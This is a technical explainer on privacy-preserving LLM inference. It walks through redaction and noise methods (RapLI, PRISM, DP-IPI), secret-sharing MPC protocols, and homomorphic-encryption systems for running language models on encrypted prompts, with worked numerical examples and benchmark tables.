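Preempt leaves every word outside its chosen types unchanged. *Risk-Aware Privacy Preservation for LLM Inference* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RapLI, a system that instead grades every word by risk. It labels detected personal details as high risk, function words and punctuation as low risk, and everything else as medium risk, and the user can change these labels. RapLI keeps low-risk words and replaces each of the others with a word from a list of similar ones, using a smaller ε for riskier words.

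For high-risk words, it also reverses the ranking, so the original word becomes the least likely choice on its list. This corrects the usual method's tendency to favour near-copies, such as a plural. With the ranking reversed, a larger ε makes a high-risk word less likely to survive, the opposite of the normal effect.

Liu and colleagues compared RapLI with CusText+, which keeps text about as useful as RapLI does. On one collection of documents, CusText+ leaked 71.74% of the personal details even at ε = 0.1. A software fault explains much of this leakage. CusText+ splits text at spaces, so a name attached to a line break becomes an unknown string, and it leaves unknown strings unchanged. The team attributes the leakage to giving all words the same ε. Across three collections, RapLI protected personal details 51.68% better on average. RapLI added about 0.1 seconds to a model call of two to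 three seconds.

RapLI's output can still be misleading. In the team's example, John, aged 45, has type 2 diabetes and gets stomach ache after taking metformin. RapLI changes him to Donald, aged 34, who has "Gender 38 physiology" and takes phenformin. The stomach ache is unchanged, but the model would be advising on a different drug.

### Keeping some prompts on the device

In *PRISM* (2026), by Zhan, Shen and colleagues, the user's device chooses one of three routes for each prompt. Harmless prompts go to the cloud unchanged, and the most sensitive ones stay with a small model on the device. For prompts in between, the device adds noise to the sensitive items it detects, the cloud model writes an outline from the noised prompt, and the small model completes the outline using the original prompt.

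Which parts count as sensitive depends partly on context. "Tokyo" is harmless in a question about geography but not in "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo". The software adds noise in two steps, each a form of randomised response. It first draws a category, such as place or date, and then a value from that category. Zhan and colleagues say more sensitive categories get stronger protection at the first step, but their formula gives those categories a larger ε there, which keeps the true category more often, and a smaller ε for the value. In practice, the noise mainly hides which name a prompt contains rather than whether it contains one.

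The team tested 160 prompts on a laptop graphics chip. GPT-4o scored the answers out of 10.

| Method | Time | Energy used by the device | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud only, no protection | 5.1 s | 296 J | 8.14 |
| PRISM | 7.9 s | 687 J | 6.88 |
| Noise on detected items only | 21.2 s | 1,771 J | 5.94 |
| Noise on every word | 20.6 s | 1,708 J | 5.72 |
| Device only | 17.8 s | 1,574 J | 5.09 |

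A quarter of the prompts were general knowledge questions, which PRISM can send directly to the cloud, so part of the saving comes from prompts that never needed protection. The team did not test the methods against attacks, so the table does not show how much privacy each one gives.

### Indirect identifiers in clinical notes

Preempt would hide Joan's name but leave "harbour pilot" in the note. *DP-IPI* (Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues, September 2026) targets this kind of detail. The researchers trained a detector on 100 hospital discharge summaries in which people had marked indirect identifiers, such as family circumstances, lifestyle and criminal history. A small language model then replaces each word in a detected passage with a randomly drawn word that suits the sentence, and the rest of the note stays the same.

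The team tested the method on hospital notes with names removed. They trained models to predict medical outcomes from the notes and scored the models on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They also trained an attacker to match each note to a patient's background description. The table gives the results at ε = 25 per word.

| Version of the notes | Predicting procedures | Predicting death in hospital | Matched, 50 candidates | Matched, 500 candidates |
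|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names removed only | 80.1 | 76.1 | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Noise on every word | 66.9 | 66.8 | 26.8% | 10.0% |
| DP-IPI | 80.1 | 75.4 | 26.0% | 8.0% |
| DP-IPI, light noise elsewhere | 74.2 | 70.7 | 11.2% | 2.5% |

DP-IPI prevented about as many matches as adding noise to every word, with almost no loss in prediction quality. But the attack was artificial, because a language model wrote the background descriptions from the notes themselves. This helps explain the near-perfect matching in the top row. The attacker also trained only on descriptions of the original notes, so an attacker that adapted to the noise might do better. Baroud and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to patients' full texts would be much harder to stop.

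Noising only the identifiers can still change medical facts. In the team's invented patient file, noise on every word turned "methadone" into "meth", while DP-IPI kept the drug's name. But DP-IPI also changed a history of smoking a pack a day for 30 years into one of alcohol for 50 months, because smoking is both a lifestyle detail and a medical fact. Likewise, replacing Joan's job, "harbour pilot", with another occupation would make her harder to find, but the advice on her working hours would be for the wrong job.

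### When the detector misses an item

All these systems share the main weakness of redaction, because the formal guarantee covers only the items the detector finds. Preempt caught 97% of the items in the translation test. At that rate, if misses were independent, about half of clinical records with 22 identifiers would still contain at least one readable identifier. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reply that detection is a separate problem and that Preempt will improve as detectors do. They also prove a version of the guarantee that counts missed items as leaked, which makes the claim accurate but leaves those items exposed.

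Baroud and colleagues' detector found 94% of the indirect identifiers in the test. Most of these were time expressions, of which it found 97%. It found only 37% of the passages about unusual circumstances, such as an injury in a prison riot, which may identify a patient better than a date does.

Adding light noise to the remaining words gives some protection to sensitive items that were missed, but it lowered the score for predicting procedures from 80.1 to 74.2. Without this noise, the model receives most of the text as the user wrote it, which is why Preempt's translations and DP-IPI's predictions came so close to those from the original text.

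The formal methods improve on redaction less than one might expect from their guarantees. A randomly chosen pseudonym hides a name as well as format-preserving encryption does, and the main advantage of encryption is that the user stores a key instead of a table of pseudonyms. The formal methods help most when the model needs only an approximate value, because noise can hide the exact value while redaction would remove too much. A clinic could add noise to a patient's weight in a question about diet, but not in a question about the dose of a drug.

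## Running a model on secret shares

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) leaves the prompt as the user wrote it, so it suits questions that depend on exact figures. Two or more parties run the model together on secret shares of the data, and one party's shares reveal nothing on their own.

Suppose the clinic wants to hide the number 7. Its software draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 63, and gives it to Party A. Party B gets the number that brings the total to 7 when counting restarts at 0 after 99. That number is 44, because 63 + 44 = 107, which wraps round to 7. The numbers 63 and 44 are secret shares of 7. Party B learns nothing from the 44, because for every possible secret exactly one first share would have produced 44, and all first shares were equally likely. Real systems wrap round at a much larger number, such as 2⁶⁴ in *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023).

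Parties can add shared numbers without exchanging any messages. If the clinic also shares the number 5 as 81 and 24, Party A adds 63 and 81 to get 44 (after wrapping), and Party B adds 44 and 24 to get 68. The results, 44 and 68, add up to 112, which wraps to 12, the correct sum. Multiplying by a number that everyone knows also takes no messages, because each party multiplies its own share.

Multiplying two shared numbers is harder. (63 + 44) × (81 + 24) expands into four products. Party A can compute 63 × 81 and Party B can compute 44 × 24, but 63 × 24 and 44 × 81 each need one share from each party. If either party sent its share to the other, the recipient could work out the secret.

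### Multiplying with a prepared triple

The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses random numbers prepared beforehand. The parties receive shares of a random a, a random b and their product c, without learning any of the three. Say a is 3, b is 4 and c is 12. To multiply x = 7 by y = 5, the parties open x − a and y − b, meaning that they tell each other their shares of these two differences and add them up. They get 4 and 1, and use the identity

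xy = c + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)·(y − b) = 12 + 4·4 + 1·3 + 4·1 = 35

Both parties now know the 4 and the 1, but they hold a, b and c only as shares. Each party therefore multiplies its share of b by 4 and its share of a by 1, then adds both results to its share of c. Only Party A also adds 4·1, so that the total includes it once.

| Number | Party A's share | Party B's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
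| x | 63 | 44 | 7 |
| y | 81 | 24 | 5 |
| a | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| b | 17 | 87 | 4 |
| c | 72 | 40 | 12 |
| x − a (opened) | 13 | 91 | 4 |
| y − b (opened) | 64 | 37 | 1 |
| xy | 94 | 41 | 35 |

Opening x − a is safe because a could be any number from 0 to 99, so a difference of 4 fits every possible x equally well. This holds only if a is used once. If the parties used the same a to multiply a second secret, 9, they would open 6, and by comparing it with 4 they would learn that the two secrets differ by 2.

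The method also works for whole matrices. The parties open two matrices of differences in one exchange, whatever their size. An exchange in which the parties must wait for each other's messages before continuing is called a round.

### Comparing numbers that nobody can see

A language model also has to find the largest of several scores and treat large and small values differently. Both need comparisons, which can't be done directly on the shares, since 63 and 44 stand for the same number as 3 and 4. One solution is to convert the shares into shares of each binary digit and work through the carries, as in adding by hand. This takes several rounds of communication per comparison.

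Function secret sharing avoids most of those rounds. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) describes it as splitting a function into two keys, one for each party. Each key hides the function, and the two parties' results add up to the function's true result. Both parties can see the input they apply their keys to, so they first hide its true value by adding a random number, called a mask (unrelated to the masks used in redaction).

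In a small version, numbers wrap around after 9 and the parties test whether a hidden x is less than 5. A dealer, who prepares random material for the parties, picks the mask 6 and lists the answer for every masked value they might see. For example, a masked value of 8 means that x is 2, so the answer is yes. The dealer then splits each answer into two bits that differ for "yes" and match for "no", and gives each party one row of bits.

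| Masked value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer (only the dealer knows) | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Party A's bits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Party B's bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If x is 7, the parties open 7 + 6 = 13, which wraps to 3. Each party looks up its own bit for 3. The bits match, which means 7 is not less than 5, but neither party knows this because each has seen only its own bit. The two bits are shares of the answer, and the parties can use them in the next step without opening them.

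For 64-bit numbers, the row would have 2⁶⁴ columns. Function secret sharing replaces the row with a short key from which a party can compute any entry it needs. Gupta and colleagues' basic building block is a function that is 1 at one secret input and 0 everywhere else. By their formula, a key for this function takes about 950 bytes for 64-bit inputs. The parties compute more and send fewer messages than with ordinary shares, but the dealer has to make new keys for every comparison.

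### One pass through the model

The parties start with shares of the prompt and, in some systems, of the weights. Every layer takes shares as input and outputs shares, a rule Dong and colleagues spell out for PUMA. Because the shares reveal nothing, the parties can run all the model's layers in sequence.

The parties must look up each token's embedding without learning which row of the table they are reading. They do this by multiplying the table by a secret-shared list with one entry per vocabulary item, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. In the earlier system MPCFormer, the user's device makes this list. In PUMA, the device sends only shares of the token's number, and the parties build the list by testing that number against every vocabulary entry. With the 128,000 entries of Llama 3.1 8B, that would be 128,000 hidden tests per token. Dong and colleagues found that PUMA's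 lead over MPCFormer on GPT-2 shrank as the text grew longer, and they attribute this to the tests. If the user's device has the embedding table, it can do the lookup itself and send the parties shares of the result.

The effort of multiplying by the weights depends on who knows them. If the weights are public, each party multiplies its own shares and sends nothing. If the weights are shared too, the parties use a matrix triple and one round. If the provider is one of two parties and holds the weights in readable form, the parties can use homomorphic encryption (HE), which lets the server compute on values it cannot decrypt. For example, suppose the weight is 5, the user's device holds the share 63 and the server holds 44:

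1. The server multiplies its own share by 5 and gets 220, which wraps to 20.
2. The device sends 63 in encrypted form. Without decrypting it, the server multiplies it by 5, subtracts a random 30 and sends back the result, still encrypted.
3. The device decrypts 285, which wraps to 85, and keeps it as its new share.
4. The server adds the 30 to its 20 and keeps 50.

Adding 85 and 50 gives 135, which wraps to 35. The device does not learn the weight, because the random 30 hides it, and the server does not learn the 7.

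In attention, the parties multiply queries by keys, and later attention weights by values. Both factors in each product depend on the prompt, so neither party knows either factor, even when the model's weights are public. For each product, the parties need either a fresh matrix triple or two encrypted exchanges, one for each cross-term.

Softmax is the longest of the non-linear steps. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, break it into six operations. For the scores 3, 1 and 2, they run as follows:

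1. Find the largest score, 3.
2. Subtract it from every score, which gives 0, −2 and −1.
3. Take the exponential of each, which gives 1, 0.135 and 0.368.
4. Add these up to get 1.503.
5. Compute the reciprocal, 0.665.
6. Multiply each exponential by it, which gives 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245.

In softmax, the parties can add and subtract without exchanging messages. To find the largest score, they compare hidden scores in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. In Sigma this takes two rounds per level, or 14 rounds for 128 scores. Subtracting the largest score from every score makes them all zero or negative, so their exponentials lie between 0 and 1. PUMA approximates each exponential with (1 + x/32)³², which takes five squarings. For x = −1 this gives 0.362, where the exact value is 0.368. Sigma instead splits each 16-bit input into two halves, looks up each half in a 256-entry table and multiplies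 the results, because a single table would need 65,536 entries. Computing the reciprocal of the sum once and multiplying each exponential by it avoids a separate division for every score.

Most systems use the fact that GELU is almost 0 for inputs below −4 and almost equal to its input above 3. PUMA fits two polynomials to the part in between. Knowing which piece of the curve applied would reveal roughly how large the hidden value was, so the parties compute all the pieces and use shared yes-or-no bits to keep the right one. Sigma starts from a simpler curve, the larger of x and 0, and subtracts a small correction read from a table of 256 entries. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a comparison that needs fewer resources but is sometimes slightly wrong. These errors have little effect because the polynomials on either side of a boundary nearly agree close to it. For example,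 an input of −3.98 gives almost the same result on the wrong side of −4.

Layer normalisation needs the mean, the squared differences from the mean, and one division by a square root for each token. Each party can compute its share of the mean on its own, and each square takes one multiplication. The square root is harder because its input has no useful upper or lower limit, so a lookup table covering every possible value would be enormous. Gupta and colleagues convert the input into a 13-bit format similar to scientific notation, which covers a wide range with 8,192 table entries. MPCFormer avoided the problem by using a different kind of normalisation when estimating its overhead. When Dong and colleagues made the same swap in an unencrypted copy of BERT, its score on a grammar test fell from 0.616 to −0.020, where 0 is no better than guessing.

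### Rounding after every multiplication

Shares are whole numbers, so the parties represent fractions by scaling them up. Sigma multiplies everything by 2¹² and PUMA by 2¹⁸. The product of two scaled numbers is scaled twice, so the parties must cut off the extra digits before the next step, or the numbers would soon exceed the range the shares can represent.

In decimals, 1.25 × 2.50 becomes 125 × 250 = 31,250, with four digits after the decimal point instead of two. The parties want 312, for 3.12. Suppose they add a secret mask of 47,380 to the product and reveal only the sum, 78,630. If they drop the last two digits of the sum and of the mask and then subtract, they get 786 − 473 = 313. This is one too high because the sum's last two digits, 30, are smaller than the mask's, 80. To correct it, the parties have to compare 30 with 80 without revealing the mask. They need a second correction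 if the sum has wrapped round.

Many systems skip the comparison and let each party cut the digits off its own share, which adds almost no overhead. Gupta and colleagues reject this method because recent work showed that it doesn't meet the standard definition of security. Their protocol takes one round and 2 bits of traffic for a number whose range is known. Otherwise it takes three rounds, and about 80 bits for a 50-bit number.

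### Choosing a token and keeping the cache

The last matrix product leaves the parties with shares of one score for every vocabulary entry. Most simply, each party can send its shares to the user's device, which adds them up, picks a token and splits it into new shares for the next pass. The user then sees all the scores, which reveal more about the model than the chosen token does. To avoid this, the parties could find the highest score themselves with the same kind of tournament as in softmax, and send the device only their shares of the winning token. For 128,000 entries this takes 17 levels, or 34 rounds with Sigma's protocol.

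Under MPC, each party can cache its own shares of the keys and values of earlier tokens without making them any more readable. Each new token then needs only its own row of attention scores. But the parties still need unused masks and triples for each new token, so the preparation grows with the length of the answer. Das and colleagues report that private text generation became a separate goal in 2026, with systems that keep the cache hidden using HE, either alone or combined with secret sharing.

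### Rounds and traffic

The number of rounds depends on how many steps must happen one after another, while traffic depends on how many numbers the parties exchange. For a 128-token prompt, one layer of GPT-2 computes GELU 393,216 times, but Sigma's version for graphics processors can do all of these in the same five rounds.

| Step | Rounds | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lookup | Few, since the tests run side by side | Grows with the vocabulary |
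| Multiplying by weights | None if the weights are public, otherwise one | Grows with the matrices |
| Attention products | One each | Grows with the prompt and the length of the embeddings |
| Softmax | The most, mainly to find the largest score | Grows with the square of the prompt length |
| GELU | 5 to 7 in Sigma | High, since every number in the layer needs it |
| Layer normalisation | Several | One root per token, but a square and a product for every number |
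| Rounding | 1 to 3 after each multiplication | 2 to 80 bits per number in Sigma |

Ma and colleagues estimate the running time as

computing time + 2 × traffic per party / bandwidth + rounds × round-trip time

The projected times for BERT-base, a 12-layer model, imply about 1,100 rounds for 128 tokens. With a round trip of half a millisecond, as between machines in the same building, the parties wait 0.6 seconds in total. At 4 milliseconds, they wait 4.5 seconds, and more bandwidth would not help because the delay comes from distance.

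The non-linear steps still cause most of the communication rounds, but they no longer always cause most of the traffic. When Ma and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 128 tokens, GELU, softmax and layer normalisation together produced 42% of the traffic. The rest came mostly from matrix products and rounding, and better protocols for the non-linear steps do not reduce that traffic.

### Who the computing parties are

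In the simplest arrangement, the user's device and the provider's server are the only parties. BumbleBee, Iron (2022) and BOLT (2024) all work this way and use HE for the matrix products, as in the example with the weight of 5. For the non-linear steps, BumbleBee uses oblivious transfer, a protocol in which one party offers two messages and the other receives the one it chooses. The sender does not learn which message was chosen, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message. For instance, a party with a secret yes-or-no bit can use it to choose between two masked values without revealing the bit.

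These systems need little setup beyond encryption keys and preparation for oblivious transfer, and no outsider has to prepare anything. But the user's device has to stay connected and take part in every round. Encrypted results can also be very wasteful, because each one holds a long list of numbers and the parties need only a few of them. BumbleBee clears out the unneeded entries and merges many results into one before sending them, which cuts the traffic for matrix products by 80% to 90%.

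PUMA uses three computing parties. The user and the model's owner can send them shares and then leave, or act as two of the three parties themselves. The software splits each secret into three shares and gives each party two of them. Suppose it splits 7 into 20, 45 and 42, and 5 into 61, 13 and 31. Multiplying 7 by 5 then involves nine products of shares. The first party holds 20 and 45 of the shares of 7, and 61 and 13 of the shares of 5, so it can compute 20 × 61, 45 × 61 and 20 × 13, which add up to 4,225 and wrap to 25. The second and third parties compute the other six products and get 26 and 84. The three results add up to 135, which wraps to 35.

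Each party then holds only one share of the answer. To restore the original arrangement, it adds a random number to its share and sends the result to a neighbour. The three random numbers add up to zero, so they hide the shares without changing the total. The parties can generate these numbers by themselves after a short setup, and they need no triples. For a matrix product, each party sends only as many numbers as the result contains, however large the input matrices are. However, any two of the three parties together hold all the shares and could read everything.

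Sigma and FuseFSS use two computing parties and a dealer. The dealer prepares all the masks, triples and function keys before the prompt arrives, then takes no further part. It must not cooperate with either party afterwards, because it knows every mask and could read the values that the parties open. Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, note that the parties can also prepare this material themselves with a setup protocol, which removes the need to trust a dealer but takes more computing.

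FuseFSS needs about 160 GB of material for one pass of Llama 3.1 8B over 64 tokens, and the parties can use it only once. In Sigma, the user is one of the two parties, and in Gupta and colleagues' tests each party had 1 TB of memory and a graphics card with 46 GB. A clinic's laptop could not act as one of these parties. FuseFSS uses two servers under separate control as the parties, so the clinic only has to split its prompt in two and put the answer together.

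| System | Computing parties | Matrix products | Non-linear steps | Prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, BOLT, BumbleBee | User and provider | HE | Protocols between the two, such as oblivious transfer | Encryption keys and a setup for oblivious transfer |
| PUMA | Any three, at most one of them curious | Three-way shares | Polynomials and hidden comparisons | A short setup for shared randomness |
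| Sigma | User and provider | Triples | Function secret sharing | Masks, triples and keys from a dealer, for every pass |
| FuseFSS | Two separate servers | Triples, or none for public weights | Function secret sharing | As for Sigma, with smaller keys |

FuseFSS differs from Sigma mainly in how it builds the non-linear steps. Sigma has a hand-made protocol for each one. Ma and colleagues noticed that GELU, the exponential, the reciprocal and rounding all follow the same pattern. The parties find the range a value falls into, then apply a simple formula for that range. Their software turns a description of any such step into two kinds of key, one that gives shares of the yes-or-no answers and one that gives shares of the numbers to put into the formula.

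The software also has to hide how many ranges a key covers. The mask shifts the boundaries between ranges, and a range that wraps past the end splits into two. Whether this happens depends on the mask, so the key's size could reveal something about the mask. FuseFSS therefore pads all keys of the same type to the same size.

All of these systems assume semi-honest parties. Mosformer (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) also uses function secret sharing, but it protects against malicious parties as well.

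### What the provider has to change

The provider must replace its usual software with protocols for each layer, convert the weights to scaled whole numbers, and choose a bit width large enough to keep the answers accurate. Gupta and colleagues needed 37 bits for a tiny version of BERT and 48 to 51 for larger models.

PUMA, Sigma and BumbleBee all run published models with their original weights, so the provider does not necessarily have to retrain the model. Retraining can reduce the computation, though. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) describes a fine-tuning method that makes secure inference 3.6 to 11.3 times faster than it is after ordinary fine-tuning, while typically keeping more than 90% of the model's performance.

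With three parties, the provider also has to find independent organisations to run the other machines, connect the machines closely enough that 1,100 rounds don't take too long, and give the organisations its weights as secret shares. FuseFSS was tested with public weights, which suits open models. A company that sells access to a secret model would have to split its weights into secret shares between the two servers, which Ma and colleagues' method allows, or use a two-party system and keep the weights on its own machine.

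If a model ran on secret shares, the provider could not read the prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep some prompts for a time to detect misuse, which they could not do with shares. Ma and colleagues suggest controlling who has access, limiting how many requests each user can make, and checking answers when the system reveals them. But if only the user may read the answer, that last check would have to run on the user's device, where the user could switch it off.

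## Computing on encrypted text without further contact

With homomorphic encryption alone, the user's device only has to send the encrypted prompt and receive the answer, whereas under secret sharing the parties may exchange messages a thousand times during one pass through a model. The device splits the prompt into tokens, looks up their embeddings, encrypts the embeddings with a secret key and uploads the ciphertexts. The server runs the model by adding and multiplying ciphertexts, and returns a result that only the device can decrypt.

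### Adding and multiplying ciphertexts

Most systems of this kind use CKKS, a 2017 encryption scheme for approximate numbers. A toy version uses whole numbers that restart at 0 after 9,999. To encrypt the number 5 with the secret key 7, the device takes these steps:

1. It multiplies 5 by 100, to leave room for fractions, and gets 500.
2. It adds a small random error, say 2, and gets 502.
3. It draws a random number, say 4,321, and computes 502 − 4,321 × 7, which wraps to 255.
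4. It sends the pair (4,321, 255).

To decrypt the pair, the device computes 4,321 × 7 + 255 = 30,502, which wraps to 502, and divides by 100 to get 5.02. The error stops an attacker from working out the key with simple algebra. A key of 7 would be easy to guess, but a real key is a list of 65,536 numbers.

The server can add two ciphertexts by adding the pairs. If (1,234, 1,661) encrypts 3, the sum is (5,555, 1,916), which decrypts to 8.01. To multiply the encrypted 5 by a weight of 4, the server multiplies both numbers in its pair by 4, and the result decrypts to 20.08. The error grows from 2 to 8.

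Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder. The product involves the square of the key, so the device must supply an encrypted version of that square in advance. The hidden numbers also grow quickly. In the toy version, 502 × 299 is 150,098, which exceeds the wrap-around limit of 10,000. Real systems therefore start with a much higher limit. After each multiplication, the server divides the ciphertext and the limit by the scaling factor, here 100. Starting from a limit of 10¹², four multiplications reduce the limit to 10,000, which is too low for a fifth. A ciphertext's level is the number of multiplications it has left.

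A higher starting limit allows more multiplications but makes the encryption easier to break unless the key grows too. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses limits of up to 1,747 bits, or about 526 decimal digits, which is still far too low for a whole language model.

### Refreshing a ciphertext

The solution is bootstrapping. The server refreshes a used-up ciphertext by decrypting it under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. Suppose the pair (4,321, 255) is down to a limit of 10,000. The server first treats it as a pair with the original limit of 10¹². Decrypting it would now give 30,502 instead of 502, because the total no longer wraps at 10,000.

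The server has to remove the extra 30,000 without seeing it. A sine wave that repeats every 10,000 has the same height at 30,502 as at 502. With suitable scaling, its height near zero almost equals the input, so the server computes a polynomial that approximates this wave. In the toy version this gives about 494 instead of 502. Real systems get much closer by keeping the hidden number small compared with the limit.

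Computing the polynomial uses up levels too. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system in which 13 levels remain after each bootstrap. One bootstrap takes 368 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100 graphics card, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. In work by You et al., a bootstrap takes only 19 milliseconds on the same type of card, though with different settings.

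Bootstrapping often accounts for most of the running time. When Kanpak and Unat generate text with GPT-2 small, bootstrapping takes about 395 of the 544 seconds per token. In larger models, which have much bigger weight matrices, multiplying by the weights can take longer than bootstrapping. In *MOAI* (2026), each layer of Llama 3 8B takes about 18 seconds for multiplying by the weights and about 3 for the separately listed bootstraps.

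### Packing many numbers together

A ciphertext with a key of 65,536 numbers can hold 32,768 values in separate slots. One addition or multiplication acts on every slot at once. The server can also rotate the values, which moves them all by the same number of slots.

Suppose the server wants to multiply a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by an encrypted vector (5, 6). It first multiplies the vector by the matrix's diagonal, (1, 4), and gets (5, 24). It then rotates the vector to (6, 5) and multiplies it by the remaining entries, (2, 3), to get (12, 15). The two results add up to (17, 39), the correct answer.

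Rotations are among the slowest operations after bootstrapping, so the arrangement of the values affects the running time. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, encrypted a whole 128-token prompt and ran the model on one H100. The computation took 1,652 seconds with a layout adapted from an earlier system and 366 seconds with their own layout, which lets the server reuse weights it has already converted for use with ciphertexts.

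Some systems fill the slots with several prompts and report the average time per prompt, which is shorter than the time a user would wait. Lim and colleagues point out in their tutorial that filling the slots this way requires several users to share a key, or one user to send several prompts at once.

### Polynomials in place of softmax and GELU

CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate, so the server has to replace each non-linear step with a polynomial. A simple one for GELU is 0.5x + 0.4x².

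| x | GELU | 0.5x + 0.4x² |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.000 | 4.400 |
| −0.5 | −0.154 | −0.150 |
| 0.5 | 0.346 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 4.000 | 8.400 |

The polynomial works well near zero and fails at 4 and −4. A polynomial with higher powers of x can cover a wider range. Kanpak and Unat use one of degree 47 for GELU. It takes about six levels because repeated squaring reaches high powers quickly.

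Under secret sharing, the parties can use hidden comparisons to choose between several formulas. Comparisons take a lot of computation in CKKS, so Fan and colleagues fit one polynomial to the whole range of expected inputs. They estimate that range by running the model on ordinary text. Two large text collections gave similar ranges, but an unusual prompt could still push a value outside them, where the polynomial may be badly wrong, and the server could not detect this.

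Language models make the problem harder because a few of their internal values are huge. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, found inputs as large as 2,244 to the normalisation step in Llama 2 7B. They reduced the maximum to 7.65 by starting every prompt with a few fixed tokens, which absorb the extreme values. They also rotate the model's internal vectors to spread a single large entry over many smaller ones. For example, (0, 0, 0, 8) can become (4, −4, −4, 4). The provider builds the rotation into the weights beforehand, which leaves the model's output unchanged and requires no retraining.

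For softmax, Park and colleagues subtract a fixed upper bound from the scores instead of searching for the largest one. They then divide the scores by 4 and compute the exponentials with a polynomial of degree 15. To undo the division by 4, the server squares the results and rescales them to add up to one, then repeats both steps once. With exact arithmetic, this would give the same result as ordinary softmax.

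The rescaling is the hard part, because the sum it divides by can vary widely. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this division with a second encryption scheme, TFHE, which handles one number at a time and can evaluate a function by table lookup while it refreshes a ciphertext. For 1,024 scores, the non-linear parts of softmax took 44.1 seconds with CKKS alone, 57.9 seconds with TFHE alone, and 22.2 seconds with CKKS for the exponentials and TFHE for the division.

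Another option is to change the model. *Power-Softmax* (2024) describes language models of about 1.4 billion parameters trained with a replacement for softmax that suits encryption. Lim and colleagues' tutorial compares two systems for the older model BERT-base. The system that keeps the original functions takes 602 seconds, and the one that replaces some of them and retrains the model takes 344 seconds. Better software has since reduced the time more than retraining did, with You and colleagues running the design that keeps the original functions in about 25 seconds on one graphics card.

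### Generating an answer

As with secret shares, the simplest way to choose each token is for the user's device to decrypt the scores, pick a token and send back its encrypted embedding, but the device then has to stay online throughout. Kanpak and Unat estimate that getting 16 tokens from GPT-2 small would keep it online for 4.72 hours, and that choosing tokens on the device would save the server only 2.2% of its time per token.

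To avoid this, the server must choose the token without knowing which one it chose. A standard way to sample is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and add up the probabilities until the total passes it. With probabilities of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, the running totals are 0.665, 0.755 and 1, so a draw of 0.7 selects the second token. Under encryption, the server cannot see where to stop, but it can pack the totals into slots and compare many of them with the draw at once. *Hyperion* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) samples from 32,000 candidate tokens this way in 0.14 seconds, about 100 times faster than earlier methods.

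Kanpak and Unat's system, published in October 2026, runs the whole generation loop on the server. It always picks the highest-scoring token. The selection step produces an encrypted list of ones and zeros, like the one parties use to look up embeddings under secret sharing. The server uses this list to fetch the token's encrypted embedding and appends it to the text so far. It also stores the keys and values of earlier tokens as ciphertexts, at the level attention will need, so it can use them later without a bootstrap.

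The system also plans every bootstrap in advance. The server performs the same operations for every prompt of a given length, so it can work out each ciphertext's level before it starts. At the start of each stage, it refreshes a ciphertext only if too few levels remain for that stage. The resulting formula predicted the number of bootstraps exactly in all 20 measurements of the unoptimised system at different text lengths.

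With the schedule fixed, the server can skip bootstraps whose results never reach the output and let several small groups of values share a single bootstrap. The table shows the effect on generating one new token with GPT-2 small, with 33 tokens of text and one H100.

| Version | Bootstraps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 11,751 | 4,715 s |
| Unneeded work skipped | 10,023 | 4,059 s |
| Shared bootstraps added | 2,535 | 1,331 s |
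| Encrypted cache added | 1,072 | 544 s |

Before this, the server needs about 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and produce the first token. The user also has to fix the length of the answer in advance, because the server cannot see when the model produces its end-of-text marker. Kanpak and Unat used random weights, which do not affect the running time, so they did not test the quality of the writing. They checked the output against an unencrypted copy of the same model. In a test of a smaller model with 13 prompt lengths, the encrypted version chose a different token at one length.

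### Encrypting only the end of the prompt

In January 2026, Park and colleagues ran a much larger model, Llama 2 7B, on eight consumer graphics cards (Nvidia RTX 4090s). Only the last 128 of the prompt's 4,096 tokens were encrypted. Processing the prompt took 85 seconds and each output token took 33 seconds, so a 100-token answer would take about 56 minutes.

Both times are estimates. The team timed one of the model's 32 layers, at 2.659 seconds for the prompt and 1.025 seconds per output token, and multiplied by 32. The estimates also exclude the time needed to choose the next token. In slides from March 2026, Park and colleagues report 15 seconds to the first token and 1 second for each later one, with 128 encrypted tokens on eight newer RTX 5090 cards.

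The server processes the first 3,968 tokens as ordinary text and keeps their keys and values in readable form. It then combines them with the encrypted tokens, which takes much less work than multiplying two ciphertexts. Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the readable part reveals nothing about the encrypted part. Everything after the first encrypted token must also be encrypted, including the answer, so the user has to put the secrets last.

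The provider can still read the rest of the prompt. In the slides' example, a user asks for tea houses in Taipei, preferably calm and traditional. Encryption starts only when the user gives a street and a time. The provider learns the city and the user's tastes, but not where the user will be that afternoon.

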